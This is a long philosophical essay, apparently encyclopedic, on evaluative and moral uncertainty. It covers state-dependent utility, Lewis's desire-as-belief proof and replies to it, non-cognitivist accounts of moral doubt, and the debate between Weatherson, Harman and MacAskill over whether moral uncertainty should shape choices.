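The cake example is of limited help because an agent who accepts its meta-utility function has no doubts about value. She is certain that cake is worth 8 if Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, but she doesn't know who shot whom. Enough historical evidence would resolve her uncertainty. She would have evaluative uncertainty if she began to wonder whether an assassination in 1963 should affect the value of cake, a question that historical evidence can't answer.

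Another difficulty for the reduction is that many philosophers think fundamental truths about value, if there are any, hold in every possible world. If so, "achievement is what makes a life good" can't be true in some worlds and false in others, and at least two of the four rows in the doctor's table describe something impossible. This doesn't refute the reduction, because the same difficulty arises in mathematics. Someone may reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that the billionth digit of π is 7, although that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. But standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so a defender of the reduction has to treat states as possibilities the agent can't rule out, rather than as ways the world could really have been.

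With that adjustment, the reduction seems to pass this test. The doctor can treat claims about value as states, as long as she doesn't expect to find out which claim is true by learning more about her options.

### Evidence about evaluators

The omelette maker can break the egg into a saucer and smell it. Suppose her credence that it is rotten is 0.1. Suppose also that a rotten egg smells bad with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.01. If the egg smells bad, Bayes' rule raises her credence to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 0.91. Anyone who accepts these figures, including how often rotten and good eggs smell bad, will reach the same credence.

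Evaluators don't yield predictions in this way. The doctor will publish the same papers and see her family equally often whether achievement or belonging is what matters. After a year in the laboratory, she may feel that achievement is hollow and take this as evidence against the achievement evaluator. But to use Bayes' rule, she needs to know how likely she was to feel this way if achievement is what matters, and people who disagree about value may well disagree about that likelihood too. She might also change her mind because of a philosophical argument, without observing anything about her options.

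According to Arbital, moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Suppose that the right utility function is U₁ if a quantum coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails, but the coin was in a sealed box that explosives have since destroyed. An agent who thinks she can never find out how the coin landed will behave exactly as if she were certain of a single utility function, 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂.

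If nothing could ever change the doctor's credences, then, she would behave just like her colleague, who is certain that achievement deserves 0.6 of the weight and belonging 0.4. This seems right about her behaviour, given that she maximises expected value, but it doesn't distinguish evaluative uncertainty from uncertainty about the state of the world, because how a coin landed is an ordinary state of the world. An agent could be just as unable to find out what happened on a distant planet, and nobody would conclude that she had no doubts about it.

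The lack of agreed evidence is therefore a difference of degree. It gives some support to Bradley and Drechsler's view that evaluative uncertainty is usually severe, but it doesn't stop evaluators from being states. It does make degrees of belief about evaluators harder to measure with bets. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, held that an agent's degree of belief in an event shows in the bets she would accept on it. Someone can settle a bet on the egg by checking it, but no one could settle a bet on whether achievement is what makes a life good.

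### Credence and scale

Even if we knew every choice the doctor would make among gambles over the three posts, we couldn't work out her credences. Suppose her credences were 0.3 in the achievement evaluator and 0.7 in the belonging evaluator, and that the achievement evaluator's numbers were 3.5 times as large:

| Option | Credences 0.6 and 0.4, original numbers | Credences 0.3 and 0.7, achievement × 3.5 |
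|---|---|---|
| Research post | 6 | 10.5 |
| Village practice | 4 | 7 |
| Post in a town | 7 | 12.25 |

Every number in the last column is 1.75 times the one beside it. The two descriptions therefore rank the posts in the same way, along with every gamble over them. In general, if p and q are two sets of credences that give no evaluator a zero, then

pᵢ × vᵢ = qᵢ × (pᵢ / qᵢ) × vᵢ,

so changing the scale of each evaluator can cancel out any change in the credences. A credence of only 0.01 in achievement would fit her choices as well, if we multiplied that evaluator by 148.5. We can't tell whether she thinks achievement is probably what matters, or thinks it almost certainly isn't but would be enormously important if it were. Her choices reveal only the product of credence and scale.

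Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and it affects ordinary states as well. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adapts an example from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Someone is indifferent between receiving a small sum in dollars if an event happens and receiving the same sum if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her probability for the event must be 1/2. But suppose that a dollar buys one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and that a euro, rather than a dollar, is worth the same to her either way. Then the dollars are worth twice as much to her if the event happens, so she must think it half as likely to happen as not, a probability of 1/3, even though her choices are the same in both cases.

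Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only because it takes the utility function to be the same in every state. As Baccelli explains, the axioms don't imply this assumption. Whenever a state-independent utility function fits someone's choices, infinitely many state-dependent ones fit them equally well, each with different probabilities. Edi Karni calls the assumption a convention with no implications for people's choices. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler show that the probabilities are not uniquely determined when utility can depend on events, and they offer a separate economic argument for selecting one set of them.

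The problem arises for both evaluators and ordinary states, but this gives a defender of the reduction little support, because the convention is much more reasonable for the omelette maker than for the doctor. We can usually find a prize that is worth about the same to the omelette maker whether or not an egg is rotten, and use it to measure her credences. The doctor's evaluators disagree about what makes things valuable, and we would be assuming away that disagreement if we assumed that value stays the same whichever one is correct. The town scores 7 on both evaluators, but treating those 7s as equal presupposes a common scale. Baccelli notes that the problem remains under expected utility theory even when no state-independent function fits the agent's choices, which is the doctor's situation.

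Jacques Drèze and other economists have argued that choices can reveal an agent's probabilities when the agent can influence which state occurs. The doctor might make the grant more likely by working harder on her application, and we could learn something about what the grant is worth to her from how hard she is willing to work. But she can't do anything to make it more likely that achievement is what matters.

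Baccelli argues that such influence isn't necessary, because the beliefs of some people who don't maximise expected utility can be recovered without it. Such a person may have a set of probability functions and judge each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected utility. Different options are then judged by different probabilities, so no single change of scale can cancel them all out. The argument requires a sufficiently varied set of probabilities, and it assumes that utility depends on the state in the same way for every option. It doesn't apply to an agent who maximises expected value, as the doctor does.

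We could instead ask the doctor for her credences. Many economists are reluctant to rely on what people say about their beliefs, but others, such as Robert Nau, think there is no better way to learn someone's true probabilities. If the doctor says her credence in achievement is 0.6, we can infer from her choices that she is using the original scale. If she says 0.3, she must be multiplying the achievement evaluator by 3.5. We would then know which scale she uses, but not which one she ought to use. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, raises this as a problem for maximising expected value, because the rule depends on comparisons of value between axiologies and we need an account of what makes such comparisons true.

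The most serious difficulty for the reduction is putting different evaluators on a common scale. When the doctor enters vᵢ(x) in her table, she assumes that outcome x has the value vᵢ gives it if vᵢ is correct. That is trivial for each evaluator alone. But when she enters two evaluators in the same table, she also assumes how much is at stake if one is correct compared with the other, and neither evaluator contains that information. Something else must fix the scale before the reduction can turn doubt about the evaluator into doubt about the state.

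### Sorting hard cases

In practice the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. One way to separate them is to imagine that the agent knows every fact that isn't itself about value, including facts about people's feelings and preferences, and ask whether she would still be unsure.

| Question | Would she still be unsure? | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Do shrimps feel pain? | No | Outcome |
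| Is pain bad in itself? | Yes | Evaluative |
| Will she enjoy a new career? | No | Outcome |
| Is enjoyment what matters in a career? | Yes | Evaluative |
| How bad is it to boil shrimps alive? | Partly | Mixed |
| Would a new career be better for her? | Partly | Mixed |

Whether shrimps feel pain is a question about what goes on in shrimps, not about value, even though it is extremely hard and perhaps no experiment will ever settle it. This shows again that a lack of decisive evidence doesn't make a doubt evaluative. But if "pain" just means a feeling that is bad to have, then the question is partly about what is bad, which makes it partly factual and partly evaluative.

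How bad it is to boil shrimps alive depends on an empirical fact, whether shrimps feel pain, and an evaluative one, whether pain is bad whoever feels it. Suppose a cook has a credence of 0.5 that shrimps feel pain and 0.9 that pain is bad whoever feels it, and that these doubts are independent. If both claims are true, boiling a pan of shrimps has a value of −10, and otherwise it has a value of 0. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × −10 = −4.5. If a biologist convinced her that shrimps feel pain, it would fall to −9. A biologist couldn't resolve her remaining doubt about whether a shrimp's pain is bad in the way her own is.

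Someone who wonders whether she would enjoy a new career is uncertain about her own future feelings. This is option uncertainty, because it concerns what would happen if she made the change. The theory of adaptive utility mostly deals with this kind of uncertainty. Cyert and DeGroot's consumer buys different brands to learn what she likes, which is a fact about herself, and Boutilier's program assigns probabilities to facts about its user. Both models use the mathematics of evaluator sets, but neither involves uncertainty about which evaluation function is correct, unless what is good for someone is simply what she likes.

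Sometimes there may be no fact about one's own values to discover in advance. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing. Whichever she chooses, she will learn to appreciate the skills it involves. She can't decide by consulting her existing tastes, because the decision will shape them. She might accurately predict that she would enjoy either one once she had taken it up, and still wonder which taste would be better to have.

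An Ethical Subjectivist would not accept this way of sorting the cases, because on that view apparent doubt about value must really be doubt about a fact. This is plausible for the car buyer, who may not have found out how much she likes speed. It is less plausible for someone deciding whether to help a friend or look after her own interests, because she may know which she prefers and still not know which she should do.

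## Whether a standard of value can be an object of belief

In giving the doctor a credence of 0.6 in the achievement evaluator, we assume that she can believe "achievement is what makes a life good" and that this belief helps determine how much she should want the research post. Philosophers who follow David Hume think that beliefs represent the world, that desires move us to act, and that no belief rationally requires a desire. David Lewis tried to prove them right using decision theory. Non-cognitivists hold that value judgments are themselves something like desires, in which case the doctor would have no belief about value to be more or less confident in.

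### Desire as belief

In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1988) imagines a department choosing between two job candidates. One member likes the first candidate and wants nothing to do with the second, but votes for the second because she believes that hiring him would be good. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief moved her to act against her desires. Lewis replies that she also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which lacked the warmth of her liking for the first.

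He gave his opponent's view a precise form, the Desire-as-Belief thesis. A rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If A° stands for the claim that A is good, then

Des(A) = P(A°).

Credences run from 0 to 1, so the thesis needs a desirability scale that does too.

Lewis thought that the thesis, if true, would support objective values. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that it is more neutral, because A° could be the claim that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Many people who reject objective values would accept the thesis on that reading. Lewis's proof would work equally well against this version of the thesis, so it matters to a consumer learning her own tastes as well as to someone wondering what is really good.

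### The proof

Lewis published a complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996. The simpler one goes as follows:

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, an agent must satisfy it both before and after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.
3. Before she learns A, its desirability is P(A°). Afterwards it is P(A° | A), because she updates by conditionalisation.
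4. By Invariance the two are equal, so P(A°) = P(A° | A). In other words, A and the claim that A is good are probabilistically independent.
5. She must satisfy this condition after every update, but some updates destroy independence.

Suppose the doctor's hospital may merge with another. Her credence that the merger will happen is 0.5, her credence that it would be good is 0.4, and the two are independent. A friend whose judgment she trusts on both hospital politics and ethics then tells her that the merger will happen, or that it would be good, or both. This rules out the possibility that the merger won't happen and wouldn't be good, so she divides her credences in the other three possibilities by their total of 0.7.

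| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, and a merger is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Merger, and a merger isn't good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| No merger, and a merger is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| No merger, and a merger isn't good | 0.3 | 0 |
| Credence that a merger is good | 0.4 | 4/7 (about 0.57) |
| The same credence, given that it happens | 0.4 | 0.4 |

By the thesis, the merger's desirability is now about 0.57. If she learns that the merger is going ahead, her credence that it is good falls to 0.4, so its desirability must fall too, which contradicts Invariance. The same contradiction arises for any A, provided she is uncertain whether A is true, whether A is good, and whether at least one of these holds.

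Requiring only a rough match between desire and credence would not help, because the gap can be large and can open in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). If the friend had instead told the doctor that either the merger will happen or it wouldn't be good, the doctor's credence that it is good would have dropped to 0.25, while her credence that it is good given that it happens would still have been 0.4.

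### Ways out of the contradiction

The smallest repair is to make the credence conditional, so that Des(A) = P(A° | A). Huw Price defended a thesis of this kind in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). As Hájek and Pettit explain, Lewis showed that the original thesis amounts to this equation plus independence, and only independence fails. On the conditional version, the doctor should want the merger to degree 0.4 throughout. The drawback is that she can become more confident that the merger is good without wanting it more. This seems tolerable, because the friend's remark raised her confidence only by ruling out a case in which there is no merger. It gave her no reason to be more confident that the merger would be good if it happened.

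Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Lewis's equation but separate facts from values. They describe each possible world as a pair, much like the enlarged states of the reduction, with all the non-evaluative facts in one part and all the truths about value in the other. The probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so learning a fact leaves every credence about value unchanged. The thesis and Invariance are then both true of purely factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter.

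That last condition is demanding. Whether the merger is good depends partly on facts, such as whether the emergency department would close, so "the merger is good" isn't purely evaluative. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when A is a complete description of the facts. The agent must also avoid learning anything that connects facts with values. The friend's remark connects them, and so did the supervisor when he told the doctor both that her grant was safe and that achievement is what matters. In such cases Bradley and List would give up Invariance. If the merger's happening is evidence about whether it is good, it is unsurprising that the agent values it differently after learning that it will happen.

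Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a fully specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we can value it by that hypothesis without consulting our own opinions. His example is a case in which pain is the only good and we are all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He says that this would be good, and that his actual opinion of pain only makes him think the case extremely unlikely. Anyone who gives an outcome x the value vᵢ(x) in the state where evaluator vᵢ is correct reasons in the same way.

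Bradley and List reply that we can also have preferences about which standards are correct. The scoring rules of a decathlon settle how good a performance is, but an athlete who expects to jump well and run badly will hope that the rules favour jumpers. If she learns that she will run well, she may hope that they favour runners instead. Bradley and Stefánsson add that Lewis must assume that each complete possibility specifies how good it is. Someone can accept that "it would be good if it rained" is true or false without accepting the same of "it would be good if it were good that it rained", let alone of an endless series of such claims.

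Hájek and Pettit offer a different way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. In Lewis's thesis, "A is good" expresses the same proposition whoever considers it and whatever she has learned. Hájek and Pettit let the proposition vary with the agent's state of mind, as the content of "I am hungry" varies with the speaker. On some ethical theories, for example, "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A". When the doctor's credences change, "the merger is good" may then express a different proposition, whose probability still matches her desire.

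Lewis foresaw this reply and called it too easy. Some proposition will have a probability matching almost any degree of desire, and he saw no reason to identify that proposition with A's being objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories give independent reasons for the variation. Consequentialists, for instance, may hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, as judged by the agent. But if "good" varies between speakers, one person who calls the merger good and another who denies it aren't contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit think their conversation still has a point if both people assume their attitudes would agree unless one of them had gone wrong. The variation is a bigger problem for the doctor, who wants to know whether the evaluator she doubted last year is correct. She can't gather evidence on that question if its meaning changes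 as she learns.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. They interpret desirability as how welcome a piece of news would be, or more generally the difference it would make, so anything already certain has a desirability of zero. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 that she will survive the day, and surviving is 100 points better than dying. Jeffrey's formula then gives surviving a desirability of 1 and dying −99, since (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −99) = 0. At a credence of 0.999, they become 0.1 and −99.9, and once she is certain she will survive, surviving has a desirability of 0.

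But surviving was always 100 points better than dying, and only the zero point moved. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the underlying ranking of worlds can stay fixed, and they use this to reassure people who believe in objective value. If we measured from a fixed point instead, learning that she will survive would not change the value of surviving. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, counts Jeffrey among those who accept Invariance or something that implies it. The news interpretation is reasonable for desire but suits evaluators less well, since surviving the day is no less good when it is certain.

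### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the thesis without relying on Invariance. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone saves them. We are almost certain, say with a credence of 0.95, that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. By the thesis, our credence that it would be good to save both should then be about 1.9, which is impossible. To avoid this, our credence that it would be good to save Ann could be at most about one-half, or about one-sixth if six friends were in the water.

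The trouble is that the thesis has room for only two verdicts, good and not good, so a strong desire has to come from a high credence. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that we desire a thing to the degree that we expect it to be good. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the claims that the world is good to degrees g₁, g₂ and so on. Then

Des(A) = Σ gᵢ × P(Gᵢ | A).

We can now be almost certain that saving Ann is good to degree 5 and saving both is good to degree 10. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents can both accept this, because they disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

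Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's. They divide A into cases according to how good the world is. Every world in the case with goodness gᵢ has desirability gᵢ, so the case does too. Averaging the desirabilities of the cases, weighted by their probabilities given A, gives Broome's formula.

Anyone who accepts Broome's formula but rejects Invariance faces a complication. Learning A leaves P(Gᵢ | A) unchanged, so if each Gᵢ is a fixed proposition, the right-hand side of the formula can't change. Yet on the news interpretation the desirability of A does change. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the Gᵢ must pick out different worlds as the agent learns, which commits them to something close to Hájek and Pettit's view. Measuring value from a fixed point avoids this problem but may raise another. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire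 by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases.

### Which evaluator sets the theorem affects

Lewis's theorem is about credences, so it doesn't apply to evaluator sets without weights. It also doesn't apply to the doctor's colleague, whose 0.6 measures importance rather than credence.

Expected value across evaluators is more vulnerable to Lewis's argument. The formula Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a) uses the agent's credences in the evaluators, not her credences given that she takes option a. If every evaluator assigned only 1 for good or 0 for not good, the formula would be exactly Lewis's thesis. Finer scales handle the case of Ann and Bob but don't restore independence, and Lewis gave a similar argument against a version with many degrees of goodness.

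Suppose the doctor trusts her own instincts, so that finding herself in the research post would be evidence that achievement is what matters and would raise her credence in that from 0.6 to 0.8. She now values the post at 6, less than the 7 she gives the town. But if she took the post, she would value it at 8, just because she had learned that she took it.

She could respond by using conditional credences from the start, as in Broome's formula. The research post is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she should take it. This avoids Lewis's contradiction, but causal decision theorists would object that she is choosing the post because taking it is evidence that it is good, even though nothing she does can make achievement matter. They would ask how good the post would be if she took it, keep her credence at 0.6, and recommend the town. Bradley and Stefánsson show that causal decision theory has its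 own version of Broome's formula and that Invariance fails there too, so this position is also consistent.

When an agent's options tell her nothing about which evaluator is correct, she gets the same answer either way. This was the tacit assumption in the doctor's original example, and it is reasonable for many choices. Lewis's theorem therefore shows that someone who uses credences about value has to decide whether her own choices can count as evidence about value, not that such credences are incoherent.

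### If value judgments aren't beliefs

Non-cognitivists think that to judge lying wrong is to have a desire-like attitude towards it, which can't be true or false. (Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn share much of this view but think we can still speak of moral truth and belief.) People are obviously sometimes unsure what is right. Non-cognitivism might seem to rule this out, and in 2002 Michael Smith used moral uncertainty to argue against it.

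Makins (2021) reconstructs the argument in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*. Moral judgments differ in certitude (how confident we are), importance (how good or bad we judge a thing to be) and robustness (how well the judgment survives reflection and new information). For example, we may be equally confident that lying and torture are wrong but think torture is much worse. A desire has only strength and stability over time. Stability can account for robustness, but strength can't account for both certitude and importance.

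Suppose one person has a credence of 0.9 that telling the truth is good to degree 2, and another has a credence of 0.2 that it is good to degree 9. The expected value is 1.8 for both, so they may make the same choices. Someone who thinks moral judgments are beliefs can still distinguish the two people by their credences and the degrees of goodness, but someone who thinks each person just has a desire of strength 1.8 to tell the truth cannot.

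A non-cognitivist could deny that moral judgments vary in both confidence and degree of goodness, but few people will want to give up the difference between a confident judgment that something is slightly good and a hesitant judgment that it is extremely good. James Lenman and Michael Ridge make room for doubt by adding a belief about what a suitably idealised adviser would desire, and so concede that desire-like attitudes can't account for it alone.

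Other replies add a second attitude instead. Mark Schroeder suggested that to judge lying wrong is to be for blaming people who lie. Being for something and blaming someone can each come in degrees, so one can represent certitude and the other importance. Andrew Sepielli and Julia Staffel build on this idea. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, also claims that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can meet Smith's challenge. The Frege–Geach problem is to explain what "lying is wrong" means inside a sentence such as "if lying is wrong, so is getting your brother to lie", where the speaker expresses no attitude to lying. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Metaethical Implications*, think it surprisingly hard for non-cognitivists to accommodate moral uncertainty, though perhaps not impossible.

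### Ambivalence in place of doubt

Makins thinks ordinary desires already have the missing feature. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, which distinguishes a person with no strong feelings from one with strong feelings both ways. Leontius, in Plato's *Republic*, is an example of the second. He wants to look at some corpses he passes, but they also disgust him, and he covers his eyes for a while before giving in.

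Makins defines an agent as ambivalent between two options if she has a motivating reason for each and can't take both. The stronger and more evenly balanced the reasons, the more ambivalent she is. Ambivalence is different from the strength of an attitude. Someone may be more ambivalent about telling a polite lie than about murder, although her reasons against murder are far stronger. Like doubt, ambivalence also affects motivation. In studies of diet, smoking and drug use, people with more ambivalent attitudes were less likely to act on them.

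His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. Makins says that the student was torn, rather than uncertain as one might be about tomorrow's weather. This describes the student well, but it fits the doctor's colleague equally well. She is certain that achievement and belonging both matter, and may find it painful to give up either, so she is ambivalent but has no doubts. If moral doubt were only ambivalence, we could not distinguish her from the doctor, who thinks that one of her own two evaluators is mistaken.

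Doubt can also occur without any obvious conflict. Someone may be unsure whether treading on ants is wrong even though she has no wish to do it. Makins allows for reasons to have or not to have an attitude, so he could say that she has some reason to disapprove of treading on ants and some reason not to. However, these reasons look a lot like evidence about whether it is wrong, and a non-cognitivist would need to explain them in some other way.

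Makins is less troubled by cases like the doctor's. Philosophers sometimes describe an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in some rival theory. He replies that hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers thinks this way, and that non-cognitivists can attribute those philosophers' doubts to a mistake about what moral judgments are. He may be right about how most people deliberate, but a person who wonders whether animals matter as much as humans can think she might be wrong without assigning numbers to theories.

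A non-cognitivist can keep the evaluator set and reinterpret its weights. Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, recommend treating moral uncertainty on the model of a decision with several objectives, where each evaluator would be something the agent cares about. The numbers in the doctor's table could stay the same, but her 0.6 would mean what it means to her colleague. Makins doesn't offer a rule for choosing when ambivalent and thinks cognitivists need one too, since beliefs about value can also pull a person in two directions. (Makins's doctoral thesis, *Essays on moral doubt, meta-ethics, and choice* (2022), includes a separate model for choosing under moral uncertainty.)

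## Whether doubt about one's evaluator should affect one's choices

The doctor takes the post in the town because she isn't sure which of her evaluators is correct. Some philosophers think that this kind of doubt shouldn't affect what anyone does. Most of the debate is about morality, and its standard example is whether to eat an animal that may matter morally. Someone hedges if she avoids an option mainly because it would be very bad according to an evaluator she thinks is probably mistaken.

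### The case for hedging

Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) describes two women and argues that we should treat them differently. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure that it contains syrup, but last week she had some arsenic in a similar bottle. She should leave it out of the cake, even if it is syrup. Martha prefers steak to tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating meat is permissible, but she isn't certain. If Carla shouldn't risk poisoning people to sweeten a cake, it seems that Martha shouldn't risk doing something terrible to have the dinner she prefers. The Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) draws this conclusion, arguing that if killing animals for food is wrong, it is "in the same ballpark as murder", and that no comparable moral benefit makes up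 for the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Martha has a credence of 0.9 in an evaluator on which the cow doesn't matter and the steak is worth 1, and a credence of 0.1 in one on which the cow matters and the steak is worth −99. Tofu is worth 0 on both. The steak's expected value is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −99) = −9, so she should order the tofu. She should order the steak only if her credence that the cow matters is below 0.01. This assumes that the two evaluators share a scale.

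MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) gives a case that doesn't require comparing evaluators on a common scale. Jane can have foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the dishes equally good, but she finds it plausible that it does, which would make the risotto better. The risotto therefore dominates the foie gras: it is at least as good on both evaluators and better on one. This holds however we rescale the evaluators, and for any nonzero credence that animal welfare matters. MacAskill infers that Jane ought to choose the risotto in some sense of "ought", and that this sense must take her doubts about value into account.

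The dominance argument is persuasive but rarely applies. If Jane enjoyed foie gras even slightly more than the other dish, and her enjoyment counted for something, neither dish would dominate. An option that looks safe may also carry moral risks. Weatherson's third example is Agnes, who wants an abortion and is almost sure that it would be permissible. Continuing the pregnancy seems safe, but it wouldn't be if she had a duty not to make her own life much worse.

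### From "might be wrong" to "wrong"

We need a principle to get from "eating steak might be wrong" to "Martha shouldn't eat steak". The simplest one is that if one option might be wrong and another is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. Weatherson shows that nobody can coherently accept this principle and remain unsure whether the first option is wrong. Suppose Martha is certain of the principle, thinks that eating steak might be wrong, is sure that eating tofu is permissible, and knows all this about herself. She can then deduce that eating the steak is wrong, so she should be certain that it is, even though a question this hard should leave room for a small doubt.

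The usual reply is to use a different standard in the conclusion. The philosopher Ted Lockhart, for instance, holds that it is irrational, rather than wrong, to choose an option that might be wrong over one that definitely isn't. Martha can then be certain that ordering the steak is irrational even if she only suspects that it is wrong. Weatherson doubts that this is the right criticism of her. He argues that her situation is not like Carla's and that we therefore have no reason to look for a principle of this kind, though he doesn't try to refute every one.

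The reply avoids the contradiction, but it commits people who favour hedging to at least two standards for judging a choice, and they have to explain why the second one matters.

### False values as guides and as excuses

Weatherson is a normative externalist. He thinks the most important standards for what to do apply to people whatever they believe about those standards. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) defends a similar view, which she calls Actualism. On this view, what a person should do usually depends on what really matters morally and on her beliefs about non-moral facts, but not on her beliefs about morality.

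Actualism allows for ordinary caution. In one of Harman's examples, a police officer has promised to practise her shooting but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone.

In another of Harman's examples, the only doubt is about morality. A father has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. He has a credence of 0.9 that he ought to keep the promise, but he has been listening to a conservative speaker and has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Suppose that refusing has a value of −10 on the first view, teaching her has a value of −100 on the second, and the alternative has a value of 0 in each case. Teaching her then has an expected value of −10 and refusing has −9, so he should refuse if he maximizes expected value. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that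 his daughter could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew the reason for it.

Harman's main argument has two premises:

1. If people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view, and does what it requires, is not to blame for what she does.
2. Such people often are to blame.

The first premise rests on the assumptions that certainty is the extreme case of credence and that we can blame people only for doing what they shouldn't have done given their beliefs. To support the second, she describes Max, who kills innocent people for a Mafia family because he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it.

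People do have an excuse when they are mistaken about facts. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. On Harman's account, a person is blameworthy only if she believes that her act has the features that make it wrong, but she needn't believe that they make it wrong. This excuses Anne, who didn't know she was poisoning anyone, but not Max, who knows that he is killing innocent people.

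One reply is to reject the second premise. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Harman argues against Gideon Rosen, who thinks that people who have formed their moral beliefs responsibly are blameless for acting on them. Harman thinks that Max could have reflected as much as most people do and still be to blame. She admits that it would be odd to blame him for the killing but not for the belief behind it, so she holds that he is also to blame for the belief, because it shows that he doesn't care enough about the people he kills. This is a strong claim, since anyone may hold some false moral beliefs.

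It seems better to question the first premise. Harman expects this objection and says it makes the case for hedging uninteresting. We could ask what someone should believe about the age of the earth if she considered only what one misinformed friend told her, but she wouldn't learn from the answer what to believe. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that the question about hedging is different, because a person learns from its answer what would count as her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. If so, Max can make his best try given his terrible view and still be to blame. It seems right that good advice to someone with doubts need not excuse her for what she does when she follows it.

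Harman also compares morality with reasoning. Someone who trusts a bad method of reasoning shouldn't believe what it leads her to. But Harman finds it plausible that someone who reasons well should become a little less confident in his conclusion when a person he respects tells him his method is bad. She says that morality may work differently. If it does, the comparison gives Actualism little support.

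### Caring about whatever is right

Weatherson's main objection, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Smith, concerns motives. Smith distinguished caring about things that are in fact right or good, such as honesty and the welfare of one's children, from caring about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He called the second a fetish when it is a person's only moral concern. A good person who jumps into a river to save a child does it for the child, not because it is the right thing to do. Weatherson argues that Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in his example doesn't need to, so she could turn down the steak only out of concern for morality as such.

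Weatherson uses the distinction to answer an example from the philosopher Dan Moller. The dean of a medical school must choose between two research plans, one of which involves slightly less paperwork. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee think the easier plan would be a moral catastrophe, and everyone agrees that the other is permissible. It seems terrible for the dean to choose the easier plan. Weatherson replies that the four may know something about its effects that the dean doesn't, in which case the dean would be ignoring an ordinary risk by choosing it. But if they agree with him about all the effects and merely accept a different moral theory, Weatherson thinks the dean should ignore them.

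Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that hedging doesn't require this motive, that the motive isn't bad, and that the quality of someone's motive doesn't settle what she ought to do. The last point seems to decisively refute the objection as an argument that nobody should hedge. Someone who saves a child to impress her friends has a poor motive, but she still ought to save the child.

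Martha can also turn down the steak for a better motive, the sake of the cow, because she thinks its death may matter a great deal. Weatherson would say that a slight doubt need not change what she values. His example is a woman who gets weak evidence that her brother did something horrible and values their relationship as much as before. But he accepts that someone may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free-riding, and it is hard to see why Martha couldn't avoid one because it might be cruel. He also admits that he has no fully satisfying account of people who make sacrifices out of conscience.

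### Whether there is a further "ought"

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), distinguishes three senses of "ought". The objective sense depends only on how things are, the subjective sense allows for the agent's doubts about the facts, and the "super-subjective" sense also allows for her doubts about morality. Hedden doubts that the super-subjective sense is useful.

MacAskill uses a pair of cases to argue that such doubt should affect one's choices. In the first, a physician, Susan, has a patient, Greg, who on her evidence is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another would do the reverse. A third drug would almost cure him either way. Greg has the second condition, but Susan can't find this out. Claire Field notes that philosophers who otherwise disagree agree that it would be reckless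 to choose anything but the third drug.

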